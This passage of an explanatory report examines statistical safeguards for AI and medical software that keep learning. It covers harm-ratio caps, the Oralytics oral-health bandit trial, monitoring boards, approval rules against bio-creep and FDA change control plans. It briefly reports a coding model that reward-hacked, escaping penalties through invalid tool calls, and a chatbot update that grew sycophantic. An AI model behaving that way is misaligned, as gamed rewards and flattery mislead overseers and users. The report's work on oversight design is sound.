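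| C | 1% | 30% | 5% | 6.7% |

Reply C ends up 6.7 times as likely as before, because rescaling turns a cap of $\beta$ into a cap of $\beta/\psi(\beta)$. To keep the true ratio from exceeding 5 in this case, the developer would have to set $\beta$ to about 3.7.

The chatbot can follow the capped policy without retraining by using rejection sampling. It draws a reply from the new policy, accepts it with probability $\min\{1,\beta\pi_0/\pi_{\text{new}}\}$, and draws again after a rejection. In the example, it always accepts A and B and accepts C one time in six. When the cap is very tight, drawing from the safe policy with a matching acceptance rule leads to fewer rejected replies.

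To choose $\beta$, the algorithm starts with the smallest value, where the capped policy matches the safe one, and works upwards. At each value, it uses importance weights to estimate how much harm the capped policy would have caused. The estimate also includes an imaginary record with the worst possible harm and the largest weight expected to occur.

Suppose the safe policy's log has 1,000 replies, of which 20 were harmful, and the developer tolerates 5% harm. At some cap, each harmful reply has a weight of 2, each harmless one 0.98 and the imaginary record 4. The estimate is

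$$\frac{20\times 2+4}{20\times 2+980\times 0.98+4}\approx 4.4\%,$$

so the cap passes. At the next value the weights are 2.5, 0.97 and 5, and the estimate is 5.5%. The algorithm stops and returns the previous cap. It must stop at the first failure even if some larger cap looks safe again, because picking the most permissive cap that seems safe would favour caps whose harm the log happened to understate.

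The guarantee is that expected harm is at most

$$\alpha+\max(\alpha,\,B-\alpha)\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\alpha$ is the tolerance, $B$ the worst possible harm, and $\varepsilon$ measures how much, in proportion, the chosen cap would change if one record in the log were different. With a tolerance of 5%, a worst harm of 1 and $\varepsilon=1\%$, the limit is 5.95%. Unlike Thomas and colleagues' safety tests, which bound the chance of releasing a harmful policy, this bounds harm averaged over users and over the logs that the developer might have collected. In return, it can make a policy that would fail such a test usable by holding it closer to the baseline.

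The proof assumes that

- the safe policy's true rate of harm is within the tolerance
- someone can measure the harm in each logged reply
- the developer can compute how likely each policy was to produce it
- users keep sending the same mix of requests.

It also needs exact weights, which take too much computation because they involve every possible ordering of the records. In practice, Prinster and colleagues treat all past data as coming from one blend of the earlier policies and estimate the largest weight from a sample. This practical version therefore lacks the strict guarantee, and the evidence that it works comes from experiments.

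### Medical answers, data collection and simulated molecules

The medical experiment used GPT-3.5's answers to consumer and clinical health questions, after GPT-4o had split the answers into separate claims. The method removed claims below a confidence threshold to try to keep the share of false claims among the rest under a chosen limit. Across 20 limits from 0.5% to 10%, and 25 random splits of the data, it stayed within the limit on average and retained at least as many true claims as rival methods. This is useful for a chatbot, but it doesn't test the ratio cap, because the experiment controlled a filter on finished answers with a related method that Prinster and colleagues developed alongside the cap.

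A second experiment did use the cap. A program started with 48 records and chose ten more, one at a time, to improve its predictions about robot arms, aircraft wings or healthcare use. The records it found most informative were also the most likely to break an artificial constraint. With a tolerance of 20%, the cap held violations to that level while prediction error fell, in some cases further than without the cap.

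In the third experiment, a small language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols in a simulated version of molecule design. Without the cap, more than 80% of its proposals were soon impossible to make. With the cap, the researchers could hold that rate to a chosen level, and tolerances above 60% gave slightly better designs than no cap, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. A tolerance of 60% is reasonable when a failure wastes one simulated test, but it would be unacceptable for medical advice. None of the experiments tested a chatbot learning from its users.

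Long replies would make a cap on the whole reply's probability very hard to use. A cap of 5 on a 100-token reply lets each token's probability rise by only about 1.6% on average. If every token's probability rose by 10%, the reply would become about 13,800 times as likely, as in the earlier example of importance weights. The sampler would then accept it only once in roughly 2,800 drafts, even if the only change were a harmless one in style. Capping each token separately takes little computation but gives almost no protection, because small increases multiply over a long reply.

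A developer can avoid this by having the baseline model write five replies and letting a reward model choose one. The chosen reply can be harmful only if at least one of the five is, so the chance of harm is at most five times the baseline's rate. This gives a cap of 5 on whole replies without any likelihood calculations. However, the model has to generate five times as much text, and the cap no longer holds if the developer then trains the model to imitate the chosen replies.

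### A small shift towards flattery

Suppose a baseline model flatters 10% of the people who show it a weak business plan, and an update raises this to 15%. The KL divergence is 0.012 nats, within the strict limit of 0.02. The chi-squared divergence is 0.028, and no reply becomes more than 1.5 times as likely. A cap of 5 on that increase in likelihood would let the rate reach 50%. Even at 15%, the model would flatter 50,000 more people in a million such conversations.

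Gao and colleagues noted that a tiny, well-aimed change could alter behaviour substantially within a small KL budget. Conversely, a change of wording can use up several nats without affecting anyone.

SPIBB would also allow the shift. It guards against estimates that are wrong because there is too little data, but people often ask about business plans, so there would be plenty of records. If users prefer the flattering replies, those replies will score higher in the records, and that estimate of what users like would be accurate. Conformal Policy Control could stop the shift, but only if the developer counts flattery as a harm and has a judge that recognises it.

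Common faults are much easier to measure than rare ones. With about 700 replies from each version, a developer would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in a fault's rate from 10% to 15%. It therefore makes sense to measure common faults such as sycophancy directly and to use ratio caps for harms too rare to count.

### Bad baselines and changing users

All these limits inherit the baseline's faults. When OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update, it went back to a version that its chief executive had also called too sycophantic, and a tight limit around that version would have preserved the problem. SPIBB copies the baseline, including its faults, wherever records are scarce. If the safe policy in Conformal Policy Control already causes more harm than the developer tolerates, the method still falls back on that policy and exceeds the harm limit.

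Ratio caps are less rigid in one respect, because they restrict only increases. An update can almost eliminate a harmful reply, but it can't quickly make a good reply common if the baseline almost never gave it. If the baseline correctly warns about a dangerous drug combination 1% of the time, a cap of 5 limits the updated system to 5%. The developer would do better to correct the baseline deliberately, test the correction directly and then measure later updates against the new version. Resetting the baseline after every update would defeat the cap's purpose, since five successive updates with a cap of 5 could make a reply 3,125 times as likely.

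Changes in what users ask can raise the rate of harm even without an update. Suppose the baseline gives harmful advice in 1% of conversations about stopping a medicine and in 1 in 100,000 others. If conversations about stopping a medicine grow from 1% to 10% of the total, the overall rate of harm rises about ninefold. A cap would still hold in each conversation, but it would multiply an outdated baseline rate. Prinster and colleagues recommend monitoring for such shifts and recalibrating when they occur.

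An update can also change what users say next. If the ratio for each reply is capped at 5, it can still reach 25 over two replies and nearly ten million over ten, even if users react to each message as they did before. Harms that build up over a long conversation, like those in the lawsuits over GPT-4o, could grow far more than fivefold while every reply stayed within the cap. Capping the ratio for the whole conversation would prevent that, but it would leave the update even less room to change anything.

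## An oral-health trial run by an online learning algorithm

Researchers have tested most of the methods in the last three sections only on old records or in simulations. Oralytics, a phone app that prompts dental patients to look after their teeth, used an algorithm that learned while patients were using the app. The algorithm decides when to send a prompt. The stakes are low, but the research team has described its safeguards and failures in unusual detail.

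The main trial enrolled 79 patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles and ran from September 2023 to July 2024, after a pilot with ten people in spring 2023. Each patient took part for 70 days and used an electric toothbrush with sensors (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*). The algorithm decided twice a day whether to send a prompt, or 140 times per patient. Every Sunday it updated its policy using all patients' data so far.

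US rules required the team to register the trial in advance, including the algorithm. The team therefore designed the algorithm to run without improvised changes, whereas Cursor could rewrite its model's reward whenever it found a reward hack.

### How the algorithm decided

The algorithm is a type of bandit, a method that repeatedly chooses between options, sees the result of each choice and gradually favours what works. Oralytics used a version called Thompson sampling, which in its classic form goes like this:

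1. Start with a range of plausible values for how much a prompt helps in a given situation.
2. Draw one value at random from that range.
3. Send the prompt if the value is above zero.
4. Observe how the person brushes, and use the result to narrow the range.

If 70% of the plausible values are positive, the algorithm sends a prompt 70% of the time. It experiments more when there is little evidence and chooses more consistently as evidence builds up.

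Oralytics described each situation by the time of day, the person's recent brushing, how many prompts they had recently received, and whether they had opened the app the day before. All participants shared one model, because 140 decisions are too few to learn much about one person. In later simulations based on the trial, the shared model led to slightly better brushing than separate models (69.7 seconds against 69.4).

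The full design is in Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Oralytics Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. The reward for each decision was

$$R=\min(B-P,\;180)-C,$$

where $B$ is the number of seconds of brushing, $P$ the number of seconds spent pressing too hard, and $C$ a cost for bothering the person. The cap of 180 removes any incentive to make people brush for too long. The cost is zero if the algorithm sends nothing. A prompt incurs one charge if the person has been brushing well (over 111 seconds on average) and has been getting prompts more than half the time, and another if anyone has been getting them more than 80% of the time. The designers added these charges because a bandit looks only at the immediate result, so it would not notice that today's prompt makes tomorrow's easier to ignore.

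In most of the design simulations, each penalty was 100, so a prompt to a good brusher who had been getting prompts 60% of the time would need to add more than 100 seconds of brushing to be worthwhile.

The toothbrush measured the behaviour that the researchers wanted to improve, which is a big advantage over a thumbs-up from a user. MiWaves, a similar trial with 122 young cannabis users, rewarded its algorithm when participants engaged with the app and its messages, which they could do without using any less cannabis.

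The team overruled the data once before the main trial. In the pilot, prompts appeared to make people brush less unless they had opened the app the day before. The researchers thought a prompt should either help or do nothing, so they set that part of the starting estimate to zero. This was reasonable with data from only nine people, and the algorithm could still revise the estimate later if prompts proved harmful. But a plausible reason to expect no harm can be wrong, as it was for the doctors who prescribed encainide and flecainide.

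### Limits and fallbacks

The algorithm could only choose whether to send a reminder, so the worst results were a pointless reminder or a missed one. Another program picked the messages at random from a prepared collection.

The algorithm also had to keep the chance of sending a prompt between 20% and 80%. Instead of sending a prompt whenever the drawn value $x$ was above zero, it converted $x$ into a probability:

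$$\rho(x)=0.2+\frac{0.6}{1+5e^{-0.515x}}.$$

(Trella and colleagues' design document has 3 instead of 5 in one place, but only 5 produces the 30% chance they report for $x=0$.) A prompt that adds five seconds of brushing has a 63% chance of being sent. The algorithm averages these probabilities over all plausible values, so if it estimates that a prompt is equally likely to add or subtract ten seconds, it sends one 49% of the time. *reBandit* (2024), which describes the MiWaves algorithm, gives the same limits of 20% and 80%.

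Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*, introduce the term "algorithm fidelity" for an algorithm's responsibility to safeguard participants and keep the data useful for science. Much of the work went into planning for failures. Each morning the system wrote a 70-day schedule of prompts, using current information for that day and older information for the rest of the first two weeks. After that, every prompt had a 50% chance of being sent. A phone collected the new schedule only when its owner opened the app, so someone who never opened it again would still get prompts from the last schedule collected.

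The team also fixed three fallbacks in advance:

- If a phone could not get a new schedule, it used the last one it had saved.
- If the system could not build a schedule, it gave each prompt a 50% chance.
- If data were missing or malformed, the system stored what it had but did not learn from it.

Staff checked a dashboard every day for people who were getting too many or too few prompts, and the software emailed engineers when something failed. The team stored every version of the policy, the data behind it, the random seeds and any changes to the code. They also stored the probability of each action, without which nobody could later analyse the trial properly.

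### What went wrong

The trial used all three fallbacks. The algorithm's server went down in November 2023, affecting 23 people, and again in January 2024, affecting 24. Their phones kept using the saved schedules, and engineers restored the system the next day. In February the system could not read its database for five people, so they got prompts at random.

Another time, the automatic checks found that the algorithm could not get one participant's app data. The software had exceeded a limit on requests per minute as more people joined, so it was receiving empty replies. Engineers fixed this by making the requests more efficient.

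Staff caught one of the most serious faults when they noticed on the dashboard that very few participants had any prompts scheduled. The program that passed the algorithm's decisions to the phones had not waited long enough and had sent out blank schedules. The algorithm itself was working correctly, so checking it alone would not have revealed the fault. The program's developers fixed the problem the next business day.

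*Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes a stranger fault in MiWaves. On the first day, staff removed some fraudulent participants without updating the algorithm's list, so one participant received the decision meant for another. The developers corrected this within a day. A chatbot that adapts to individuals could make the same mistake with more private information.

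The checks did not find an unreasonable number of prompts or a probability outside the limits in either trial. This is only weak evidence that the learning itself was safe, because the limits left it little room to go wrong. Despite the monitoring, an engineering fault made the data from seven Oralytics participants unusable.

### Did the prompts help?

No paper seems to have reported the main effect of the prompts on brushing yet. Trella and colleagues provide some evidence on whether the algorithm learned anything. For each of 16 situations, they reran the trial 500 times in a simulation where prompts made no difference in that situation, then checked whether the real algorithm's estimates looked different from the simulated ones.

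The algorithm learned that prompts were worth sending in the evening to people who had been brushing badly, had received few prompts and had not opened the app, and chance was an unlikely explanation. It also learned that prompts were not worth sending in the morning to app users who already brushed well. It appeared to learn that prompts worked in the morning for poor brushers who had received more of them, but this result looked just like those from simulations in which prompts had no effect. Without those simulations, the team could easily have mistaken the pattern for learning. A striking result in one or two of 16 situations is also weaker evidence than one the researchers had predicted.

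Even where the algorithm really learned, we can't tell whether this improved anyone's brushing overall, because every participant had the algorithm. There was no comparison group that received random prompts or no prompts.

A later analysis, *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found a more basic problem: many prompts arrived after people had already brushed. It covered 69 of the participants, who had received prompts in 3,319 half-day periods. They brushed in 1,808 of those periods, but in 47.6% of the 1,808 they had done so before the prompt arrived. Fewer than three in ten prompts were therefore followed by brushing in the same half-day.

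The team asked participants for their usual brushing times at the start of the trial and never updated those times. Accounts differ on whether prompts went out at those times or an hour earlier. The algorithm could learn whether to send a prompt but not when, so more data would not have fixed the timing. Limiting an algorithm's actions keeps it from doing unexpected harm, but can also rule out the most helpful change.

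According to Gullapalli and colleagues, the follow-up trial sends prompts with a fixed 50% chance and adapts only their timing, by learning when each person is likely to brush. Veeva's *personalized digital coaching for oral hygiene adherence randomized controlled trial*, a copy of the registry entry, describes a system that also adjusts the frequency and content of prompts. Among the first 20 people to finish, the learned times fell within the three hours before brushing 58.8% of the time, compared with 48.8% for the times people had given. This does not yet show that brushing improved. The trial has a control group without coaching, and Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors* lists a planned enrolment of 230 and a completion date of September 2027.

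### Why some randomness should remain

Oralytics was a micro-randomised trial, which assigns each person a treatment at every decision rather than just once, as an ordinary trial does. With 79 people and 140 decisions each, that made about 11,000 small experiments, although those on the same person are not independent.

Such trials usually estimate the effect of one prompt on what happens next:

$$\Delta_t=\mathbb{E}\big[Y_t(\text{past},1)-Y_t(\text{past},0)\big].$$

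$Y_t$ is the brushing that follows decision $t$, "past" is the series of prompts the person has already received, and 1 and 0 mean sending and not sending a prompt. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026) uses the same kind of effect to study whether a review after each practice session helps students learn.

The algorithm chooses who gets a prompt, so simply comparing decisions with and without one can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose it makes 100 decisions about poor brushers and 100 about good ones.

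| | Chance of a prompt | Brushing with a prompt | Brushing without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor brushers | 80% | 50 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Good brushers | 20% | 120 seconds | 120 seconds |

The average is 64 seconds after a prompt and 104 seconds without one, so prompts seem to cost 40 seconds of brushing. The reason is that most of them went to poor brushers. Analysts can correct this by dividing each result by the probability of the action that produced it:

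$$\hat\Delta=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\frac{A_iY_i}{\pi_i}-\frac{(1-A_i)Y_i}{1-\pi_i}\right],$$

where $A_i$ is 1 if the algorithm sent a prompt and $\pi_i$ is the chance that it would. This gives 85 seconds with a prompt and 80 without, and the difference of five seconds is the true average effect.

These are the importance weights from the sepsis studies, but here the researchers know the probabilities because the algorithm recorded them. The limits of 20% and 80% also keep any weight from exceeding 5, whereas a probability of 1% would allow a weight of 100.

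The smooth curve also helps keep identical trials from ending with very different chances of a prompt. Suppose prompts have no effect. In classic Thompson sampling, the chance of a prompt might settle near 90% in one trial and near 10% in an identical one, because small random differences in the data determine whether the effect looks more likely to be positive or negative. Adding participants would not fix this. With the smooth curve, the chance moves towards 30% in both trials as the range of plausible effects narrows around zero. In simulations of Oralytics, *Replicable Bandits for Digital Health Interventions* (2024) found that smooth randomisation gave accurate confidence intervals when combined with a formula that accounts for the algorithm's learning.

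Because it randomises, the algorithm withholds a prompt at least 20% of the time, even when the prompt clearly helps. This does little harm in toothbrushing, but a chatbot must not give dangerous advice 20% of the time to keep its data useful for statistical analysis. A company should therefore randomise only among replies that it would be happy to give anyone.

The estimate also covers only the immediate effect. A compliment from a chatbot might improve the next message but make the user more dependent over several months. Detecting that requires comparing groups of people who use different versions for a long time.

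### What a chatbot company could borrow

Complete logging is easy to apply to AI systems that learn from user feedback. If a company stores each version of the model with the data and code that produced it, engineers can trace a fault to the update that caused it and retrain without the bad data.

An AI system that learns from live feedback can also use a fallback, as the trial did, but it has to be a trusted older model instead of a coin toss. That model should be ready to run at short notice, unlike the version of GPT-4o that took OpenAI about a day to restore. Staff can also watch simple counts for sudden changes, as Cursor did with its model's rate of editing.

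The rule against learning from malformed data is safe only if the model cannot influence what counts as malformed. In Oralytics, malformed data came from servers and phones, and the algorithm's choices could not cause more of it. Cursor's model, however, could produce malformed data itself, and it learned to escape penalties by making invalid tool calls.

A list of approved actions mostly does not carry over to chatbots, because nobody can review every reply a chatbot might write. It does suit smaller decisions, such as which model should answer or whether to show a suggestion. Probability limits roughly correspond to caps on how much more likely an update may make a reply.

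The most useful addition would be the held-out group suggested earlier, a random sample of users kept on an old version. Comparing them with other users would show the combined effect of many updates, including harms too slow for a short test to detect. Meta's A/B tests are similar, but each lasts only a week and compares a new version with its predecessor.

A held-out group would have to be large. If an old version seriously harmed one user in 10,000 and the new one harmed two, a company would need about 235,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The biggest chatbots have more than enough users for this, although measuring the harm would be difficult. People in the held-out group would miss improvements, and the company would still have to give them urgent safety fixes.

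### Who can stop the experiment

Many medical trials have an independent data monitoring board. Its members review each group's results while the trial is running, usually before the investigators can, and recommend stopping if one group is doing much worse. Oralytics did not have one, which is understandable for a trial of toothbrushing prompts.

A stopping rule written in advance prevents a board from stopping a trial too easily. If a board checks five times and applies the usual 5% threshold each time, it has about a 14% chance of finding a difference where none exists. A stricter rule, such as requiring a gap of three standard errors, reduces that to less than 1.4%. The early difference in deaths in the heart-drug trial was about 3.9 standard errors, which meets the stricter rule.

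The other mistake is finding reasons to carry on, because people who have spent years on a treatment want it to work, just as a company that has built an update wants to release it. An outside board with a written rule would have had less reason than OpenAI to overrule the testers who were uneasy about GPT-4o, if someone had thought to measure sycophancy.

The published accounts of Meta's, Cursor's and OpenAI's training loops don't describe a board like this. Unlike an outside evaluator who inspects a model before release, a board follows what happens to people afterwards. For a chatbot, it would need regular figures on harm for both the new version and a held-out group. With a million conversations in each group, counts of 150 and 100 harmful conversations would differ by just over three standard errors.

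Boards also work too slowly for some AI products. If a board met every six months, Cursor could release almost 900 checkpoints between meetings. The board would have to write the stopping rule and let software apply it. After a stop, the company would be unable to restart the updates until the board had reviewed the evidence.

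## Approving a stream of updates to medical software

Medical software that predicts illness can learn from new patients, so manufacturers want to update it often. Each update may pass its test, yet after many updates the software can perform far worse than it did originally. Drug researchers call this "bio-creep".

The problem comes from non-inferiority trials, in which a new drug passes if it is worse than the existing one by no more than a set margin. A small loss can be acceptable if the new drug is cheaper or easier to take. But if each new drug only has to come close to the one before it, treatment can get a little worse each time.

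Suppose a developer releases an update every five hours, as Cursor can, for a total of 144 updates in 30 days. If each update can pass its test while performing up to 0.1 percentage points worse than the previous version, performance could fall by 14.4 points in a month without any update failing.

Checking a margin that small also takes a lot of labelled data. For a fault that occurs in 10% of replies, a test with a 5% error rate would need about 1.1 million labelled replies from each version to show that an update hasn't raised the fault's rate by more than 0.1 percentage points. Even then, a harmless update would fail one time in five. A margin of one point would need only about 11,000 replies from each version, but 144 losses of one point add up to more than 100 points, so the tests would put no limit on the month's decline.

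Repeated testing also lets some harmful updates through by chance. If all 144 updates were harmful and each test had a 5% chance of passing a harmful update, the developer would release about seven of them. The safety tests described earlier control the risk of error for a single release, so a developer who updates constantly needs a way to control it over the whole series.

### Choosing the version to compare against

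In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated several rules for automatically approving updates to software that diagnoses a disease. The software's sensitivity is the share of sick people it identifies, and its specificity is the share of healthy people it clears.

Under their acceptability rule, a new version $f'$ is an acceptable replacement for $f$ if

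$$m_k(f') \ge m_k(f)-\epsilon_k \ \text{ for every measure } k, \qquad m_k(f') > m_k(f) \ \text{ for at least one.}$$

Here $m_k$ is the score on a measure such as sensitivity, and $\epsilon_k$ is the non-inferiority margin for that measure. The new version must therefore improve on at least one measure, and any decline on the others must stay within their margins. The simulations used a margin of five percentage points.

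Even under this requirement, a developer can make the software worse over successive updates by trading one measure against the other. Suppose one update lowers sensitivity by 2.5 points and raises specificity by 1.25, and the next lowers specificity by 2.5 and raises sensitivity by 1.25. Each is an acceptable replacement for the version before it, but together they lower both measures by 1.25 points. A chatbot could get worse in the same way if its updates alternated between refusing fewer harmful requests and answering fewer harmless ones.

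The simplest remedy is to compare every update with the original version. This prevents performance from gradually falling far below where it started, but the software can still lose any improvement it has made since. If sensitivity has risen from 70% to 80%, an update that lowers it back to 70% can still pass.

Feng and colleagues therefore designed two rules that compare each candidate with every version approved so far. They count an approval as bad if the new version is an unacceptable replacement for any of those. One rule limits the expected number of bad approvals, and the other limits the ratio of bad approvals to proven improvements.

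### A budget for mistakes

Both rules use alpha-investing, which gives the developer a budget for errors. In the simulations, the budget was 0.2 expected bad approvals in any stretch of about 15 updates. Testing a candidate at a 1.3% error rate uses 0.013 of the budget, which the developer gets back once the test is far enough in the past.

The rule based on proven improvements is more generous. If a version proves at least as good as the previous benchmark on every measure and better on one, it becomes the new benchmark and adds to the budget. One new benchmark can double the budget, and two can triple it. Feng and colleagues count benchmarks instead of approvals because a developer could inflate the number of approvals by alternating between two nearly identical versions.

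Data on a new version arrive gradually, so the rules also use group-sequential testing. The developer checks the results several times and shares one error allowance among the checks. With five checks and a total allowance of 5%, a common scheme sets the threshold at about 1.6% for each check. A clearly better version can then get approved early, while a doubtful one has to wait for more data.

The remaining technique, gate-keeping, is for when an update must beat many earlier versions. The developer compares the update with the oldest approved version, then with the next oldest, and stops at the first failure. The developer doesn't have to make each comparison stricter, as is usually necessary with many comparisons, because a bad update gets through only if it passes the first comparison it should fail. If that comparison has a 1.3% chance of wrongly passing it, the update has at most a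 1.3% chance of approval.

The table gives the sensitivity of the approved software in three of the simulations. In the first, the developer kept proposing the kind of bad trade described above. In the second, proposals improved for a while and then alternately got worse and better. In the third, every proposal was a large improvement, so the column shows the average sensitivity patients got while they waited for approvals.

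| Approval rule | Steady decline, final | Rise and fall, final | Large gains, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original | 78.8% | 69.7% | 68.2% |
| Approve everything | Useless | 71.1% | 79.0% |
| Compare with the latest version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| Compare with the original | 77.9% | 74.9% | 77.9% |
| Limit bad approvals | 77.8% | 79.9% | 75.3% |
| Limit bad approvals per improvement | 77.7% | 79.9% | 75.7% |

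Comparing only with the latest version led to bio-creep in the first simulation, where about nine updates were approved and both sensitivity and specificity fell by about seven points. Comparing only with the original led to more than 40 approvals in the second simulation, and the software lost much of what it had gained. The two rules with error budgets avoided both problems. However, they delayed updates, so average sensitivity for patients in the third simulation was about two points lower than with testing against the latest version.

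When the developer simply retrained it on a growing dataset, the software's sensitivity rose from 57% to 95–96% under every rule that allowed updates. Strict rules led to nearly the same final sensitivity as looser ones because a later version that combines several small improvements can still pass a strict rule that failed to approve them individually.

The protection is limited because the budget renews itself, so over 144 updates it would still allow nearly two bad approvals. A developer could spread an allowance of 0.2 over the whole month by testing each update at an error rate of about 0.14%, but each test would need roughly 2.4 times as much data as at a 5% rate. If the budget never renewed, it would eventually run so low that the developer would approve almost nothing. Feng and colleagues suggest that human experts could do a full review every couple of years, with automatic approval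 in between.

Their guarantees also assume that the patient population stays the same. In one simulation, every proposed version was worse on average than the one in use, but some looked better at particular times. The limits on bad approvals no longer held, and average sensitivity was 68.7%, compared with 71.2% had the original stayed in place.

### Approving updates while patients change

Keeping the original software isn't safe either, because its accuracy can decline as treatments and patient populations change. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) proposed a method that learns how cautious to be when approving updates.

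The method runs many approval strategies side by side. Some trust the developer and approve updates quickly, while others wait for a lot of evidence. After each batch of patients, the method works out how much loss each strategy would have incurred and gives it a weight proportional to

$$e^{-\eta L},$$

where $L$ is the strategy's total loss so far and $\eta$ sets how quickly the method reacts. With $\eta=1$, a strategy that has lost two units more than another gets about 14% as much weight. Approval can also be partial. A new version may start with a small share in a weighted average of predictions and gain influence as evidence builds up.

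The software can also abstain and leave the case to a doctor, which incurs a fixed loss $\delta$. The method keeps the average loss at or below $\delta+\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is again a tolerated margin. Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction, 0 for a correct one, and 0.15 for abstaining. With a margin of 0.05, the expected average loss per patient will be at most 0.20, even if the developer keeps proposing bad updates. In Feng's simulations and tests on real data, the method abstained more when performance often dropped, and approved good updates quickly when conditions were stable.

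Software that always abstained would meet this guarantee, and an average over many batches can hide a short period in which the software did very badly. The guarantee holds only if the population doesn't change too abruptly between batches and someone finds out the correct answer for a random sample of patients in every batch. A chatbot's developer would seldom learn the correct answer for a random sample of conversations.

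### Retraining on patients the model has already helped

Even complete records of patient outcomes can mislead, because a useful model changes those outcomes. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of software that predicts a dangerous fall in blood pressure in patients with sepsis. When doctors see the warning and give fluids and hydrocortisone, the patient's blood pressure does not fall dangerously, so the warning looks like a false alarm in the records.

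Suppose 1,000 patients share a warning sign, and 400 of them would die under ordinary care. A model raises the alarm for all of them, and the extra treatment halves the deaths to 200. The hospital then retrains the model on these records, and it learns that such patients have a 20% risk of death. If the alarm sounds only above 30%, the retrained model no longer triggers it, the extra treatment stops, and deaths among the next 1,000 such patients go back up to 400.

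An approval test on the same records could favor a new version that ignores the warning sign. The 200 patients whom the alarm saved survived, so the test counts them as false alarms, which lowers the old model's specificity. The new version would score higher on specificity because it would not flag them.

A simulation based on 130,000 intensive-care admissions at two US health systems, by Akhil Vaid and colleagues, estimated the damage. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time in clinical settings* (2023) gives the results for three situations:

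- A model that predicted deaths lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one round of retraining.
- A new model for predicting deaths lost 8% to 15% of its specificity if the hospital had already been using a different model, which predicted acute kidney injury.
- When the hospital introduced both models at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

The second result means that a hospital can have this problem without retraining any model, because one company's product can spoil the data that another company's product learns from. One of the researchers, quoted in University of Michigan IHPI's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, said that the findings apply to predictive models in general. The size of the losses presumably depends on how often the simulated doctors acted on a warning and how well their treatment worked.

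HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* (2023) reports that no way of updating the models maintained their performance in every case. Hospitals can at least record when the alarm sounded and what doctors did next, so that analysts can separate patients who were never in danger from those who were rescued. But if doctors treat nearly everyone who triggers the alarm, few untreated patients are left for comparison. Silencing the alarm for a random group would provide a comparison group, but could kill patients. Records from before the model went live also provide one, but they become less relevant every year.

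A chatbot could have the same problem. Suppose it responds to a certain kind of message by asking about suicidal thoughts, and this leads many people to get help. Records of those conversations would show few bad outcomes, and a model retrained on them might learn that the question was unnecessary.

### What the FDA lets a manufacturer change

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) traditionally reviewed a medical device once and required a new submission for any significant change. Since 2022, US law has let a manufacturer submit a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes listed in it without new submissions.

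FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects. The December 2024 edition, under the same title, gives the details.

The description should list a limited number of specific changes. It should also state how often the manufacturer expects to make them, whether they will happen automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The methods section covers how the manufacturer will collect new data and retrain, test and release the software, and it sets the pass mark for each change in advance. The manufacturer must keep test data separate from training data and should commit to dropping any change that fails, unless the failure is unrelated to the plan. The final part weighs the benefits and risks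 of each change and of all the changes together.

| Change | Can a plan cover it? |
|---|---|
| Retraining on new data of the same type, from the same patient population | Often |
| Accepting images from another make of scanner | Often |
| Adding a limited new input, such as the patient's age | Sometimes |
| Tailoring the device to a subgroup of its original patients | Sometimes |
| Changing the conditions or patients that the device is for | Rarely |
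| Giving the device a new intended use | No |

The FDA recommends that manufacturers compare each new version with both the original device and the last modified version. This guards against the two failures in Feng and colleagues' simulations, bio-creep and the loss of later improvements. But manufacturers propose their own margins and statistical tests for the FDA to review, so the protection over a long series of updates depends on those choices.

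US law also guards against changes accumulating from one product to the next. Most AI devices reach the market because the manufacturer shows that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has a change plan, the new device must be substantially equivalent to the version the FDA reviewed, not a version the manufacturer later modified under the plan. A modified version can be used for comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a new submission.

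The guidance is not binding, but an authorised plan has legal force. A manufacturer that departs from its plan will generally be selling an "adulterated" and "misbranded" device, and the FDA can seize the product or seek an injunction. According to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), the current version of the guidance also explains when a change still needs a new submission.

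*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung disease called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. The manufacturer retrained the software under a plan that the FDA had authorised with the original device. The updated version had to meet the original targets for overall sensitivity and specificity and be non-inferior to the previous version in subgroups of patients. Because the targets are fixed, overall accuracy cannot fall below them, however many updates are made, unless a test passes a version that should have failed.

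### How many devices have a plan?

Of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, only 43 (5.4%) had a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) found this in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, and Eglovitch (2026) reported the figures in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. Dabek and colleagues consider the low use of these plans a missed opportunity to improve the devices, and say the reasons for it are still unclear.

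Predetermined change control plans are becoming more common, at least in radiology. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 34 radiology devices with plans by April 2026, 22 of them cleared in 2025. None of the public summaries described continuous performance monitoring or specified how much drift would trigger retraining. The manufacturers may have given the FDA those details privately, but outside researchers can't check them.

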